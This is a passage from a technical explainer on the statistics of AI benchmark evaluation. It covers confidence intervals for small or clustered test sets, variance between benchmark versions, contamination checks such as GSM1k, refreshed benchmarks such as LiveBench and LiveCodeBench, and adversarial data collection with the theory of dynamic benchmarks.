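With ten GSM-Symbolic templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score in only 51% of draws. Qiu raised this to 85% by resampling whole templates to calculate the interval. The same method failed completely when all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can calculate clustered and paired standard errors.

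Even with one photograph per uploader, the bird benchmark's items may be related, for instance if thirty people photograph the same rare owl.

### When the normal approximation fails

The 1.96 in these calculations comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of many independent scores well but can be inaccurate for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives examples from a tool-use test with 20 questions. If a model gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never fail. If it gets one to three wrong, the interval extends above 100%.

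Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of different sizes, drawing true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller tests. They found similar failures for related questions and paired comparisons.

For independent right-or-wrong items, they recommend one of two replacements:

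- The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the observed score.
- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updates on the results. With c correct answers out of n, it uses the distribution Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c).

For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. They are easy to calculate and agree with the usual interval on large tests, so there is little reason not to use them.

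Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no minimum size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because the minimum depends on the setting. The approximation is fine for overall accuracy on 2,000 bird photographs. But if those photographs cover 200 species, there are only ten per species on average, so anyone who reports accuracy for each species needs the other intervals. The same applies to benchmarks that update often but have few questions per task. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, averaged 55 questions per task when Bowyer and colleagues wrote.

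### Variation between versions

Everything so far concerns sampling error within one version. A model's true accuracy also changes between versions, because the photographs in one quarter may be harder for it than those in another. Let τ be the standard deviation of its true accuracy across versions. If a benchmark has K independent versions of n independent items, the variance of the model's average accuracy is

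(τ² + p(1 − p)/n) / K.

Adding items reduces only the second term in the brackets, while adding versions reduces both. Suppose τ is 4 points and p is 80%. With 400 items per version, the sampling variance is 2² = 4, and ten versions give a standard error of √((16 + 4)/10) = 1.41 points.

| Design | Items in total | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 versions of 400 | 4,000 | 1.41 |
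| 10 versions of 1,600 | 16,000 | 1.30 |
| 20 versions of 400 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 version of 4,000 | 4,000 | 4.05 |

Quadrupling the items in each version barely reduces the error, and even an unlimited number would leave an error of 1.26 points. Doubling the number of versions reduces the error much more and needs half as many items in total as quadrupling the items per version. Accuracy on the single large version could easily be four points away from the long-run average, even though its sampling error is only 0.6 points.

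Other sources of variation behave the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated tests in which the score also depended on the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. Intervals that ignored these choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a score that was still inaccurate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges that favour particular systems, because only adding judges can reduce that variation. If an evolving benchmark uses one model judge throughout, the judge's bias could affect every version, and averaging over versions would not remove it.

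To estimate τ², organisers can calculate the variance of the observed accuracies and subtract the average sampling variance. For the two imaginary bird classifiers from the first section, this gives:

| Classifier | Variance of its eight accuracies | Sampling variance | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 points |
| B | 31.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 points |

A's estimate is indistinguishable from zero. B's variation is almost entirely between versions, so adding examples to each version would barely improve the organisers' estimate of B's average.

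Treating the 16,000 photographs as one sample gives B's 1.5-point lead in average accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points, which makes the lead look conclusive. The standard error rises to 1.8 points if the eight quarters are treated as random draws, so the lead could be due to chance. Pairing helps little because it cancels only the changes that affect both classifiers, and late summer affects only B.

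The right standard error depends on what the versions represent. Next year will contain the same four seasons, so the differences between seasons don't add error to a prediction about the full year. B led by 1.5 points in both years, so it will probably lead again. But if the agency wants to know how the classifiers would do under conditions the benchmark hasn't covered, such as an unusually cold spring, the larger standard error is the better guide, and even that may be too small.

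### Templates and instances in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, measured the same kind of split on real models. Their benchmark has 100 templates of school mathematics problems in each of 15 languages. A program makes 20 instances of each template, for 30,000 questions in total. For one model in one language, the variance of its accuracy on a template is

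σ²_template + E[q(1 − q)]/n,

where q is the model's chance of solving a given instance, E takes the average, and n is the number of instances. Dividing by the number of templates gives the variance of the overall accuracy. This is the earlier formula with templates in place of versions.

With all 100 templates and 20 instances of each, the standard error was 2.29 points, and differences between templates accounted for 93% of the variance. Going from 5 to 10 instances per template reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 reduced it by another 3%. Unlimited instances would reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

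The published figures also show how the division of a fixed number of questions affects precision. With 2,000 questions, 100 templates of 20 instances give an uncertainty of 2.29 points, while 400 templates of 5 instances would give about 1.26. However, native speakers had to translate and check every template, while the program produces instances with almost no effort, so making 20 instances of each template was still worthwhile. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 213 of the original questions to match the precision of 100 templates with 20 instances each.

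Ranking the models took much less data than measuring their accuracies precisely. Ten templates ordered the models almost as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.96, even though each accuracy had a standard error of 7.3 points. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the ten templates were part of the full set, and because the models varied widely in size, which made them easier to order than models of similar ability would be.

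The small benefit from extra instances applies to this generator, which changes names, numbers and surface details. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect extra instances would help more if the generator also changed the structure of the problems.

These results also limit what organisers can gain by generating new versions from old templates. Fifty versions built from the same 100 templates share whatever is unusual about those templates, so averaging over them would still leave an error of about 2.2 points, no matter how many more versions the program generated.

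### Dividing a labelling budget

Each version has some fixed cost, such as briefing the annotators and checking for duplicates, and each item has its own cost. If a version costs c_v before any labelling and an item costs c_i, a budget C pays for K = C/(c_v + n c_i) versions. Substituting this into the variance formula and minimising over n gives

n = (√(p(1 − p)) / τ) × √(c_v / c_i).

Versions should be larger when they are expensive to set up, and smaller when accuracy varies a lot between them. If setting up a version cost nothing, the formula would give versions of a single item, which would be useless for finding out when a model fails. Organisers therefore need to set a minimum size that makes each version informative on its own.

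A practical procedure for the bird benchmark would be:

1. **Set the precision.** The organisers decide how precisely they need the average accuracy and how large a drop in one version they want to notice.
2. **Estimate τ from earlier results or a pilot.** An estimate from four versions is typically off by about 40%, and one from 15 versions by about 20%. Qiu similarly recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. Each new version improves the estimate at no extra cost.
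3. **Convert the budget into items.** Suppose they have 24,000 labels for a year. At three labels per photograph, that pays for 8,000 photographs. Setting up a version costs as much as labelling 400.
4. **Calculate the best size for the average.** With τ at 4 points and p at 80%, the formula gives (40/4) × √400 = 200 photographs per version.
5. **Compare nearby designs**, including the error within a single version:

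| Photographs per version | Versions | Standard error of the average | Sampling error in one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 13 | 1.36 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 2.06 | 1.0 |

6. **Choose a size that also works for single versions.** Here 400 is a better choice than 200. It adds only 0.05 points to the error of the average, and a six-point drop in one version would be three standard errors instead of about two.
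7. **Make the versions different enough to count.** Splitting one quarter's photographs at random into five versions adds no information about other quarters. Versions from consecutive weeks would also resemble each other, so ten of them would be worth fewer than ten independent ones.
8. **Calculate the final interval from the spread of the version accuracies.** With only ten versions, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, because τ is itself an estimate. A standard error of 1.41 points then gives an interval of about 3.2 points either side.

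The pilot matters because questions can also account for more of the variance than prompt wording does. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and prompt wording less than 3%. The best plan was to use the budget on new questions until the pool ran out, and only then to vary the prompts.

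## Refreshing and enlarging a benchmark over time

Published test items gradually lose their value through the tuning and leaks described earlier. Organisers can counter this by replacing items, testing each model only on items newer than its training data, keeping some items hidden, or adding to a growing pool. None of these update rules requires them to look at which items current models get wrong, so a new version can still be a fair sample of its population. How often an update is worthwhile depends partly on how much old items inflate scores.

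### Measuring how far scores rest on seen items

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To test whether models had really learned to solve such problems, the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a version with 1,205 new problems, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024).

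Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer independently, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The team then discarded 170 more so that the remaining answers were about as large as GSM8k's, because models find larger numbers harder.

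The comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult, which the team checked in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

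Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both sets. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so an 8-point drop is far too large to be sampling error, but a 2-point drop for a single model could easily be chance. Even the models with large drops had learned to solve some new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

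Memorisation explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k's test problems tended to lose more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One mathematics model had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the test text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models lost very little even though their training data included a few of the test problems. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. This adds to the adaptivity gap described earlier. A fresh test set can reveal all of these effects, including the ones that don't involve a leak and that a search for copied text would miss.

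More recent evidence shows that contamination still affects leading models. In the 2026 audit described earlier, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 remembered details of the original repairs in SWE-bench Verified. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training text, and a test in which the older GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU 57% of the time. Neither figure measures how much contamination raised a model's accuracy, because a model may retain nothing from a text it saw once, and a strong model can sometimes work out a missing answer from the rest of the question. A fresh copy of a benchmark, like GSM1k, costs more to make but measures the gain directly.

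### Replacing items on a schedule

LiveBench is a language-model benchmark whose organisers regularly replace part of it. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, describe about 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis. Many questions come from recent competitions, news articles, research abstracts and datasets, and a program can check every answer. One monthly update works as follows:

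1. The organisers choose which tasks to renew, mainly the oldest and those that current models find easiest.
2. They make new questions from recent material. For a proofreading task, for example, a program inserts misspellings into new research abstracts.
3. They replace about a sixth of the benchmark and run 40 to 50 models on the new questions.
4. They publish the scores but keep the new questions private for a month.

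At this rate the whole benchmark turns over in about six months, so a leaked question inflates scores only for a short time. If the organisers always removed the oldest questions first, no question would be public for more than about five months before it was retired. A model whose training data ended more than about five months before a test could not have seen any of the questions in it, although it might have seen the material they were based on.

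If a benchmark's easiest tasks are replaced, which tasks stay in the benchmark depends partly on model results. Scores also fall even if the models stay the same, so a lower average could reflect the change in tasks. The bird benchmark avoids both problems by replacing all of its photographs each quarter, regardless of the classifiers' scores.

LiveBench's first update added 90 questions, and its second replaced 132. The rank correlation between consecutive versions was above 0.997, and average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. White and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable and that the benchmark is getting harder. The correlation is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because consecutive versions shared about 90% of their questions. The fall in scores is more notable, because only 222 of the 1,000 questions were new. If every question counted equally, models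 would have to score about five points lower on the new questions than on the old ones to produce that fall. The new questions may be harder, or models may have seen some of the old ones, but the averages are not enough to tell which.

Updates also let organisers repair mistakes. In June 2024, the LiveBench (2024) project page announced the removal of a reasoning task because ambiguous parsing of the answers had produced misleading results. Organisers should then recompute older scores without the faulty task, or the correction will look like a change in the models.

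LiveBench had grown by 2026, when *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking results, analysed 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rubric, so scores from the same release are comparable.

Scores from different LiveBench releases are not comparable, as second-hand reports of the results show. After the organisers overhauled the benchmark around the end of 2025, AIgazine's *Claude 4.5 Opus Tops LiveBench Rankings with 76.20 Global Score* gave GPT-5.1 a score of 73.3 at its high setting. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench Leaderboard* (2026) listed GPT-5.1 at 78.8%, Claude Fable 5 at 78.3% and GPT-5.5 at 80.7%. It also put o3-mini, a much older and smaller model, first at 84.6%, so the list probably mixes releases. The gap between GPT-5.1's two scores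 is almost three times the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on the list. Anyone who quotes a LiveBench score should therefore give the release and the model's settings.

### Admitting only items newer than the training data

A training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. If organisers know when each item first appeared, they can test a model only on later items. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, do this with problems from three programming-contest websites. One update works as follows:

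1. A program collects problems from recent contests and records the contest dates.
2. The organisers remove problems that contain images or accept several correct answers, and those that human contestants' results suggest are too hard for current models.
3. They collect or generate tests for each problem, about 17 on average.
4. For each model, they look up the training cutoff, or use the release date if the developer has not published a cutoff.
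5. They calculate the model's accuracy on problems from after that date.

Testing a model only on problems released after its training cutoff prevents it from scoring well by memorising the exact problems. Since the older problems stay in the collection, organisers can also compare accuracy before and after the cutoff. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, close to its release date, and GPT-4o did much worse on those released after October 2023, close to its training cutoff. Harder contests are an unlikely explanation, because they should have lowered both models' scores in the same month.

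To compare several models fairly, the organisers have to use only problems dated after the latest cutoff among them, which leaves fewer problems. LiveCodeBench had 511 problems by May 2024, but only 349 dated from September 2023 onwards. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 349 problems is about 2.7 points. In June 2026, Stanford AIMS's *LiveCodeBench* page listed 1,055 problems with results for 72 models, and marked the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that the best models could still improve. For a new model, however, the total matters less than the number of problems dated after its cutoff. If the organisers stopped adding problems, new models would eventually have no problems dated after their cutoffs.

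A recent test item does not necessarily contain a new idea. A contest problem from June may have the same solution as one from ten years earlier, with a different story around it. Jain and colleagues point out that simple rephrasing can get test items past the filters that developers use to remove them from training data. Organisers can search older material for close matches to their test items and report accuracy on the matching items separately. They should not always remove these items, because if users often give a model familiar problems, a benchmark without any would underestimate its accuracy in use.

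The subject matter of new items can also change with the date. A model may do badly on questions about this month's news because it lacks the facts, even if its reading comprehension is as good as before. For a bird classifier with a May cutoff, photographs from the rest of that year would show mostly summer and autumn birds. A drop in scores after the cutoff is therefore clear evidence of contamination only if the new items resemble the old ones in topic and difficulty. A later section explains how to link scores between versions when the items differ in these ways.

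Bug reports have dates too, so the same rule suits software engineering. The organisers would have to write or check tests for every new batch, since faulty tests have already undermined SWE-bench. They would also need to refresh both the tasks and the list of models. The log for Android Bench, a coding benchmark from Android Developers (2026), mostly shows changes to the models. After its release in March 2026, its organisers added models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and archived older ones, and in July they moved the benchmark to a new testing framework. Adding models keeps a leaderboard current but doesn't stop published tasks from leaking. A new framework can also change scores when the tasks stay the same, so organisers should run a few models on both the old and new ones.

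### Keeping a hidden reserve

A hidden reserve protects items that a date cannot, such as photographs taken before a model's cutoff but never published. It also makes tuning harder. The bird benchmark's organisers could repeat the earlier split into published and hidden photographs every quarter:

1. At the start of each quarter, the organisers split the new photographs into a public half and a hidden half.
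2. They run every submitted classifier on both halves on their own computers, and limit how often each developer can submit.
3. They publish the scores, the public half and the oldest hidden batch.
4. They stop using a batch for official scores once it is public.

Limiting submissions matters because developers can tune a classifier to photographs they have never seen, by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best.

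Scale AI kept GSM1k hidden in 2024 but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. Testing commercial models meant sending the problems to the developers' servers, so the team also kept back a few finished problems that were not part of GSM1k in case the others leaked. Scale AI's *Math* page marks the leaderboard based on GSM1k as deprecated as of January 2025, and the test set is now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Setting a release date in advance was a sensible compromise because it let outsiders eventually check the problems and answers, although GSM1k has been an ordinary static test set since its release.

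Wohnig and colleagues object that the keeper of a private benchmark has sole control over access, updates and scoring. Until the benchmark is released, outsiders have to trust that the labels are right, that the items don't favour one developer, and that nobody has seen them early. Even LiveBench, which publishes its questions after a month, depends on a single team to keep making new ones.

Wohnig and colleagues propose an alternative called PeerBench and have built a prototype. Several independent groups would supply and review the tests, and a fixed share of the items would be replaced in every round. Before testing, the groups would publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one answer changes the code. When the groups later publish a random selection of items, anyone can recalculate the codes and confirm that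 nobody swapped the items after seeing the scores.

A hash cannot show that the answers were right, or that nobody gave the questions to a favoured developer. Having several groups review the questions would help catch wrong answers, but it could make leaks more likely because more people would have access.

### Adding to a growing pool

Organisers can also keep every old item and add new ones. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) built two such pools, called Lifelong Benchmarks. Lifelong-CIFAR10 has 1.69 million images from 31 sources, and Lifelong-ImageNet has 1.98 million from 43. The sources include existing test sets, image searches and image generators.

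In one update, the organisers collect a new set of labelled images, remove duplicates, record each image's source and date, and add the set to the pool. This mainly protects against tuning to one collection's quirks, because a developer who adapts a model to one source gains little on the other 30 or 42. It protects only weakly against leaks. For example, a model that is right on 80% of unseen images and on every image it has memorised will score 98% if it has memorised 90% of the pool. The organisers should therefore also report accuracy on the newest images separately.

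A growing pool also becomes expensive to use. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that running all their models on both pools would take about 180 days on one graphics processor. They reduce this with an algorithm called Sort and Search:

1. **Record the past results.** The organisers make a table with one row per past model and one column per image. A cell contains 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong.
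2. **Sort the images.** They count how many past models got each image right and arrange the images from easiest to hardest.
3. **Choose a sample.** They pick images at regular intervals along this order and run the new model on them.
4. **Search for a threshold.** They look for the point that best separates the new model's right answers from its wrong ones. Going from easy to hard, they add 1 for each right answer and subtract 1 for each wrong one. The threshold is where the running total is highest.
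5. **Extend the threshold to the whole pool.** They predict that the model is right on every image before the threshold and wrong on every image after it.

Suppose a new model is right on images 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of a sample of ten. The running total is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It peaks at the sixth image, so the organisers predict that the model is right on the easiest 60% of the pool.

The same method works for a new image, with the roles of models and images swapped. The organisers rank the past models by accuracy and run a few of them on the image to predict which of the others would classify it correctly. On Lifelong-CIFAR10, fewer than 15% of these predictions were wrong when 64 of the 31,250 models were run.

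### What Sort and Search saves and where it fails

Prabhu and colleagues reduced the computing time from 180 days to about five hours by testing each new model on 2,048 images. This reduction applies only to new models. To sort the images, they still needed results from past models on the full pool, using 6,000 models for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 50 for Lifelong-ImageNet.

With only 100 sampled images, 15% to 17% of the predictions for individual images were wrong. The error in overall accuracy can be much smaller, because wrong predictions in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the easier half of the pool and 20% of the harder half. The best threshold is in the middle, so the predicted accuracy is 50%. The true accuracy is 55%, so the predicted accuracy is off by five points, although the predictions are wrong for 15% of the images.

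Organisers who want only the overall accuracy can skip Sort and Search and average the model's results on 2,048 random images, which gives a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points. Sort and Search has the advantage of also predicting the result for each image. Prabhu and colleagues argue that checking these individual predictions is a better test of an estimation method, since a method could get the overall accuracy exactly right while being wrong about every image.

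The error due to sampling almost disappeared with 100 to 1,000 images, so larger samples soon stop helping. Nearly all the remaining error arose because the images that were difficult for new models differed from those that had been difficult for old ones. Among the 167 models tested on Lifelong-ImageNet, every pair tended to get the same images right, though for some pairs the tendency was slight. A single order of difficulty is therefore a reasonable but noisy approximation. The CIFAR-10 models all came from one collection of related network designs, so they probably shared an order of difficulty more closely than unrelated models would.

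In an extreme case, a bird classifier might be trained almost entirely on night photographs, which older classifiers found hard. Suppose it classifies every image in the harder half of the pool correctly and every image in the easier half incorrectly, so its accuracy is 50%. The running total falls steadily and then climbs back to zero. Predicting that the classifier is always right then fits the sample as well as predicting that it is always wrong, so the estimated accuracy is either 100% or 0%. A plain average of the same sample would give the correct 50%.

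Real models are rarely so unusual, but milder cases matter for robustness. If older classifiers had no trouble with late-summer photographs, Sort and Search would rank those photographs as easy and predict that classifier B, from the first section, gets most of them right, even though B does worst in late summer. Organisers can check how well the threshold fits the sampled images. If it predicts the wrong result for 30% of them, they should run the model on many more images, with enough from each season or source to measure its accuracy there. Prabhu and colleagues suggest using different difficulty orders for different groups of models, or making no predictions for models that fit none of those orders.

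### Pooling items from many benchmarks

A pool can also combine items from benchmarks that score answers in different ways. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) pools individual items from several large collections, with one set for language models and another for models that also process images. A user types in a topic such as "immunology", a search program retrieves the matching items, and a statistical method ranks the models on them.

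First, the results on each item become a ranking of the models that answered it. This puts right-or-wrong answers, numerical scores and human preferences into the same form. The Plackett–Luce model then gives each AI model a strength γ. The probability that A comes first, B second and C third is

γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C).

If three models have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the probability that they rank in that order is 5/10 × 3/5, or 30%. A program finds the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable. Two models that never answered the same item can still be compared if comparisons with other models link them.

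Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with rankings by average score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.99 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 0.88 on HELM, but only 0.64 on LMMs-Eval, a collection for models that process images. A τ of 0.64 means that about 18% of model pairs changed order. The rankings stayed fairly stable when the team removed 95% of the results at random. In a real pool, however, results are not missing at random, because new models tend to have results on new benchmarks and developers choose which results to publish.

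The ranking also depended on the topic. Rankings based on 1,000 items about one topic had an average τ of 0.83 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.93 for 1,000 random items. Some of the difference may come from irrelevant items that the search program retrieved, but a model's overall rank is an imperfect guide to its rank on a particular topic.

The main drawback for measuring robustness is that a ranking discards the accuracies, so it could stay the same even if every model lost 20 points. Combining rankings can also give odd results, since one model may rank above another on each of two sets of items but below it when the sets are combined, though Ghosh and colleagues found that this caused little trouble in practice. Organisers who build such a pool should still keep every individual result so they can calculate accuracy wherever the scoring allows. ONEBench gives each item a permanent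 identifier, so users can publish the exact list of items behind a score and others can test new models on the same items after the pool has grown.

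## Adding examples that current models get wrong

Adversarial data collection, unlike the update rules described so far, chooses new items based on how models answer them. People or programs search for examples that a particular model gets wrong and add them to the dataset. This keeps a benchmark difficult as models improve, and it can produce good training data. But a test built this way is hardest for the model that the search targeted, so it can rank models in the wrong order.

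### One round of collection

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds of adversarial collection for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. One round works as follows:

1. A paid writer receives a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a statement for which that answer is correct.
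2. The current model answers, and the writer sees the probability it assigned to each answer. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
3. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it may have failed, and two other people check the answer. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. The organisers discard the example if the checkers and the writer still disagree.
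4. The organisers build the test set only from confirmed failures. The training set also includes statements that the model got right.
5. They train a new model on all the data so far and begin the next round with it.

One passage, for example, contrasted melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A writer then wrote the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The passage contradicts this statement, but the model labeled it true.

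The failure rates below are shares of all the statements that people wrote.

| Round | Target model | Training examples | Test examples | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

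BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019. In rounds 2 and 3, a program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model. Round 3 also added passages from news, fiction and other sources, which probably explains why the failure rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, confirmed failures fell to 6.9%.

The checkers mattered more as the models improved. They did not confirm about 38% of the apparent model errors in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3. When a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of its disagreements with the writers come from the writers' mistakes.

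Training on the collected adversarial examples improved accuracy on similar examples. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data scored 32.8% on the three test sets combined, about the same as guessing. Adding the adversarial examples to its training data raised this to 53.7%, while accuracy on two ordinary tests, SNLI and MNLI, changed by less than half a percentage point.

### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into an open web platform where anyone could try to fool a model. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Other people checked the examples that fooled a model.

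The organisers adapted the method to each task. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, because the correct answer often depends on context. To test whether models can tell positive from negative texts, they compared writers who started from scratch with writers who edited a sentence from a real review. The edited sentences were more varied, so giving writers real material partly offsets their tendency to repeat the same few tricks.

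Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) dates Dynabench's release to 2020, but MLCommons, an industry consortium that later took over the platform, gives 2018. By the handover, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. MLCommons planned to use it for a wider range of benchmarks, including competitions to build better datasets. Facebook Research's original code page, *dynabench*, now directs contributors to MLCommons. MLCommons' undated page *Data-centric ML* still names Dynabench as the platform for its research group's work, but this is weak evidence that people were still adding adversarial examples in 2026.

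### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds are too few to show whether adversarial collection keeps helping. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, therefore ran 20 rounds, which they could afford because they used only ten passages. They compared three ways of collecting training data:

- Writers worked without a model.
- Writers tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
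- Writers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each method produced 550 statements per round. Three other workers then labelled each statement without seeing the writer's answer. If all three agreed, the researchers kept the statement. Otherwise they asked two more workers and required four of the five to agree. This left about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per method.

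To compare the methods on a test that favoured none of them, the researchers had eight specialists write 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model. The researchers then removed 21 statements that too many crowd workers got wrong.

For the first four rounds, data collected without a model produced the most accurate classifier. After 20 rounds, data collected against the retrained model was best, leading to 26% fewer errors than data collected without a model. The best classifier reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as those collected without a model, so a small budget is better spent on the latter.

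Some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, the model that writers had tried to fool. The error rates imply a gain of about 5.5 points for RoBERTa, but when Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the same data, the gain was 2.7 points (85.8% against 83.1%). On tests that used other passages, all three methods gave similar results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many adversarial rounds can improve a model on the material they cover, but no evidence that they improve accuracy after a distribution shift.

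### A formal model of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether such rounds must keep producing better models. Let D be the population of examples that matter, and D₀ the population that ordinary collection samples. In round t, developers train a classifier hₜ on the current mixture Dₜ. Annotators then find its failures. Let Fₜ be the distribution of those failures, which is D restricted to the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The next mixture gives equal weight to the starting data and to the failures from every round so far:

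Dₜ₊₁ = (D₀ + F₀ + F₁ + … + Fₜ) / (t + 2).

After the first round, for instance, half of the data comes from ordinary collection and half consists of the first classifier's failures.

The main result depends on four assumptions:

- Data is unlimited, so sampling error plays no part.
- Annotators can draw a representative sample of all the failures in D.
- Some available classifier is right on every example.
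- In each round, developers find a classifier whose error on the current mixture is at most ε.

A classifier whose error of ε seems acceptable could still misclassify most of the night photographs or most of the juvenile gulls, so the goal is to get the error on D well below ε.

### Why three rounds help

Shirali and colleagues combine the classifiers from the first three rounds by majority vote. The vote is wrong on an example only when at least two of the classifiers are. For simplicity, we assume that D₀ and D are the same.

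1. The first classifier, h₀, is wrong on at most ε of D.
2. Half of the second mixture is D and half is h₀'s failures. Since h₁ has an error of at most ε on the whole mixture, its error on each half is at most 2ε. The chance that h₀ and h₁ are both wrong is therefore at most ε × 2ε = 2ε².
3. The third mixture has three equal parts, so h₂'s error on each is at most 3ε. The chance that h₀ and h₂ are both wrong is at most ε × 3ε = 3ε², and for h₁ and h₂ it is at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε².
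4. Adding the three pairs gives an error of at most 11ε² for the majority vote.

At ε = 5%, the bound is 2.75%. At ε = 10%, it is 11%, which does not guarantee any improvement over a single classifier. If D₀ differs from D, the bound also includes 8εd, where d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can differ between the two populations. Starting from unrepresentative data can therefore remove much of the benefit.

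### Why further rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that the error can stay at ε²/8 or more no matter how many rounds follow. They prove this by constructing a small group of examples, K, that every classifier gets wrong.

In an example with ε = 10%, K is 0.125% of the population. Each classifier fails on 2.5% of the population, which consists of K and a new group of examples that no earlier classifier got wrong. K is only 5% of each classifier's failures, so almost all the failures that annotators collect belong to the new group.

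The next classifier gets all the earlier groups right but still fails on K. Its error is therefore 5% on each set of earlier failures and 2.5% on the original population. Both are well within the permitted 10%, so developers never have to fix K to meet the limit.

After 20 rounds, developers can reuse an earlier classifier. It is wrong on all its own failures, but by then those can make up as little as 5% of the mixture, so its total error stays within 10%. Every classifier is wrong on K, so no majority vote can correct the errors there.

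The proof shows only that progress can stop in this way. Shirali and colleagues tested whether it does with real training by simulating the process on CIFAR-10 images and on SNLI. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect classifier was possible. The majority vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that resembled the constructed case by round 4 tended to have more errors after 25 rounds (correlation 0.46). The networks were very small, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism occurs than that it would stop a modern model from improving.

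The steady gains in Wallace and colleagues' experiment are consistent with the theory. The theory assumes unlimited data from the start, but their early classifiers were trained on only a few hundred examples, so some of the later improvement came from having more data.

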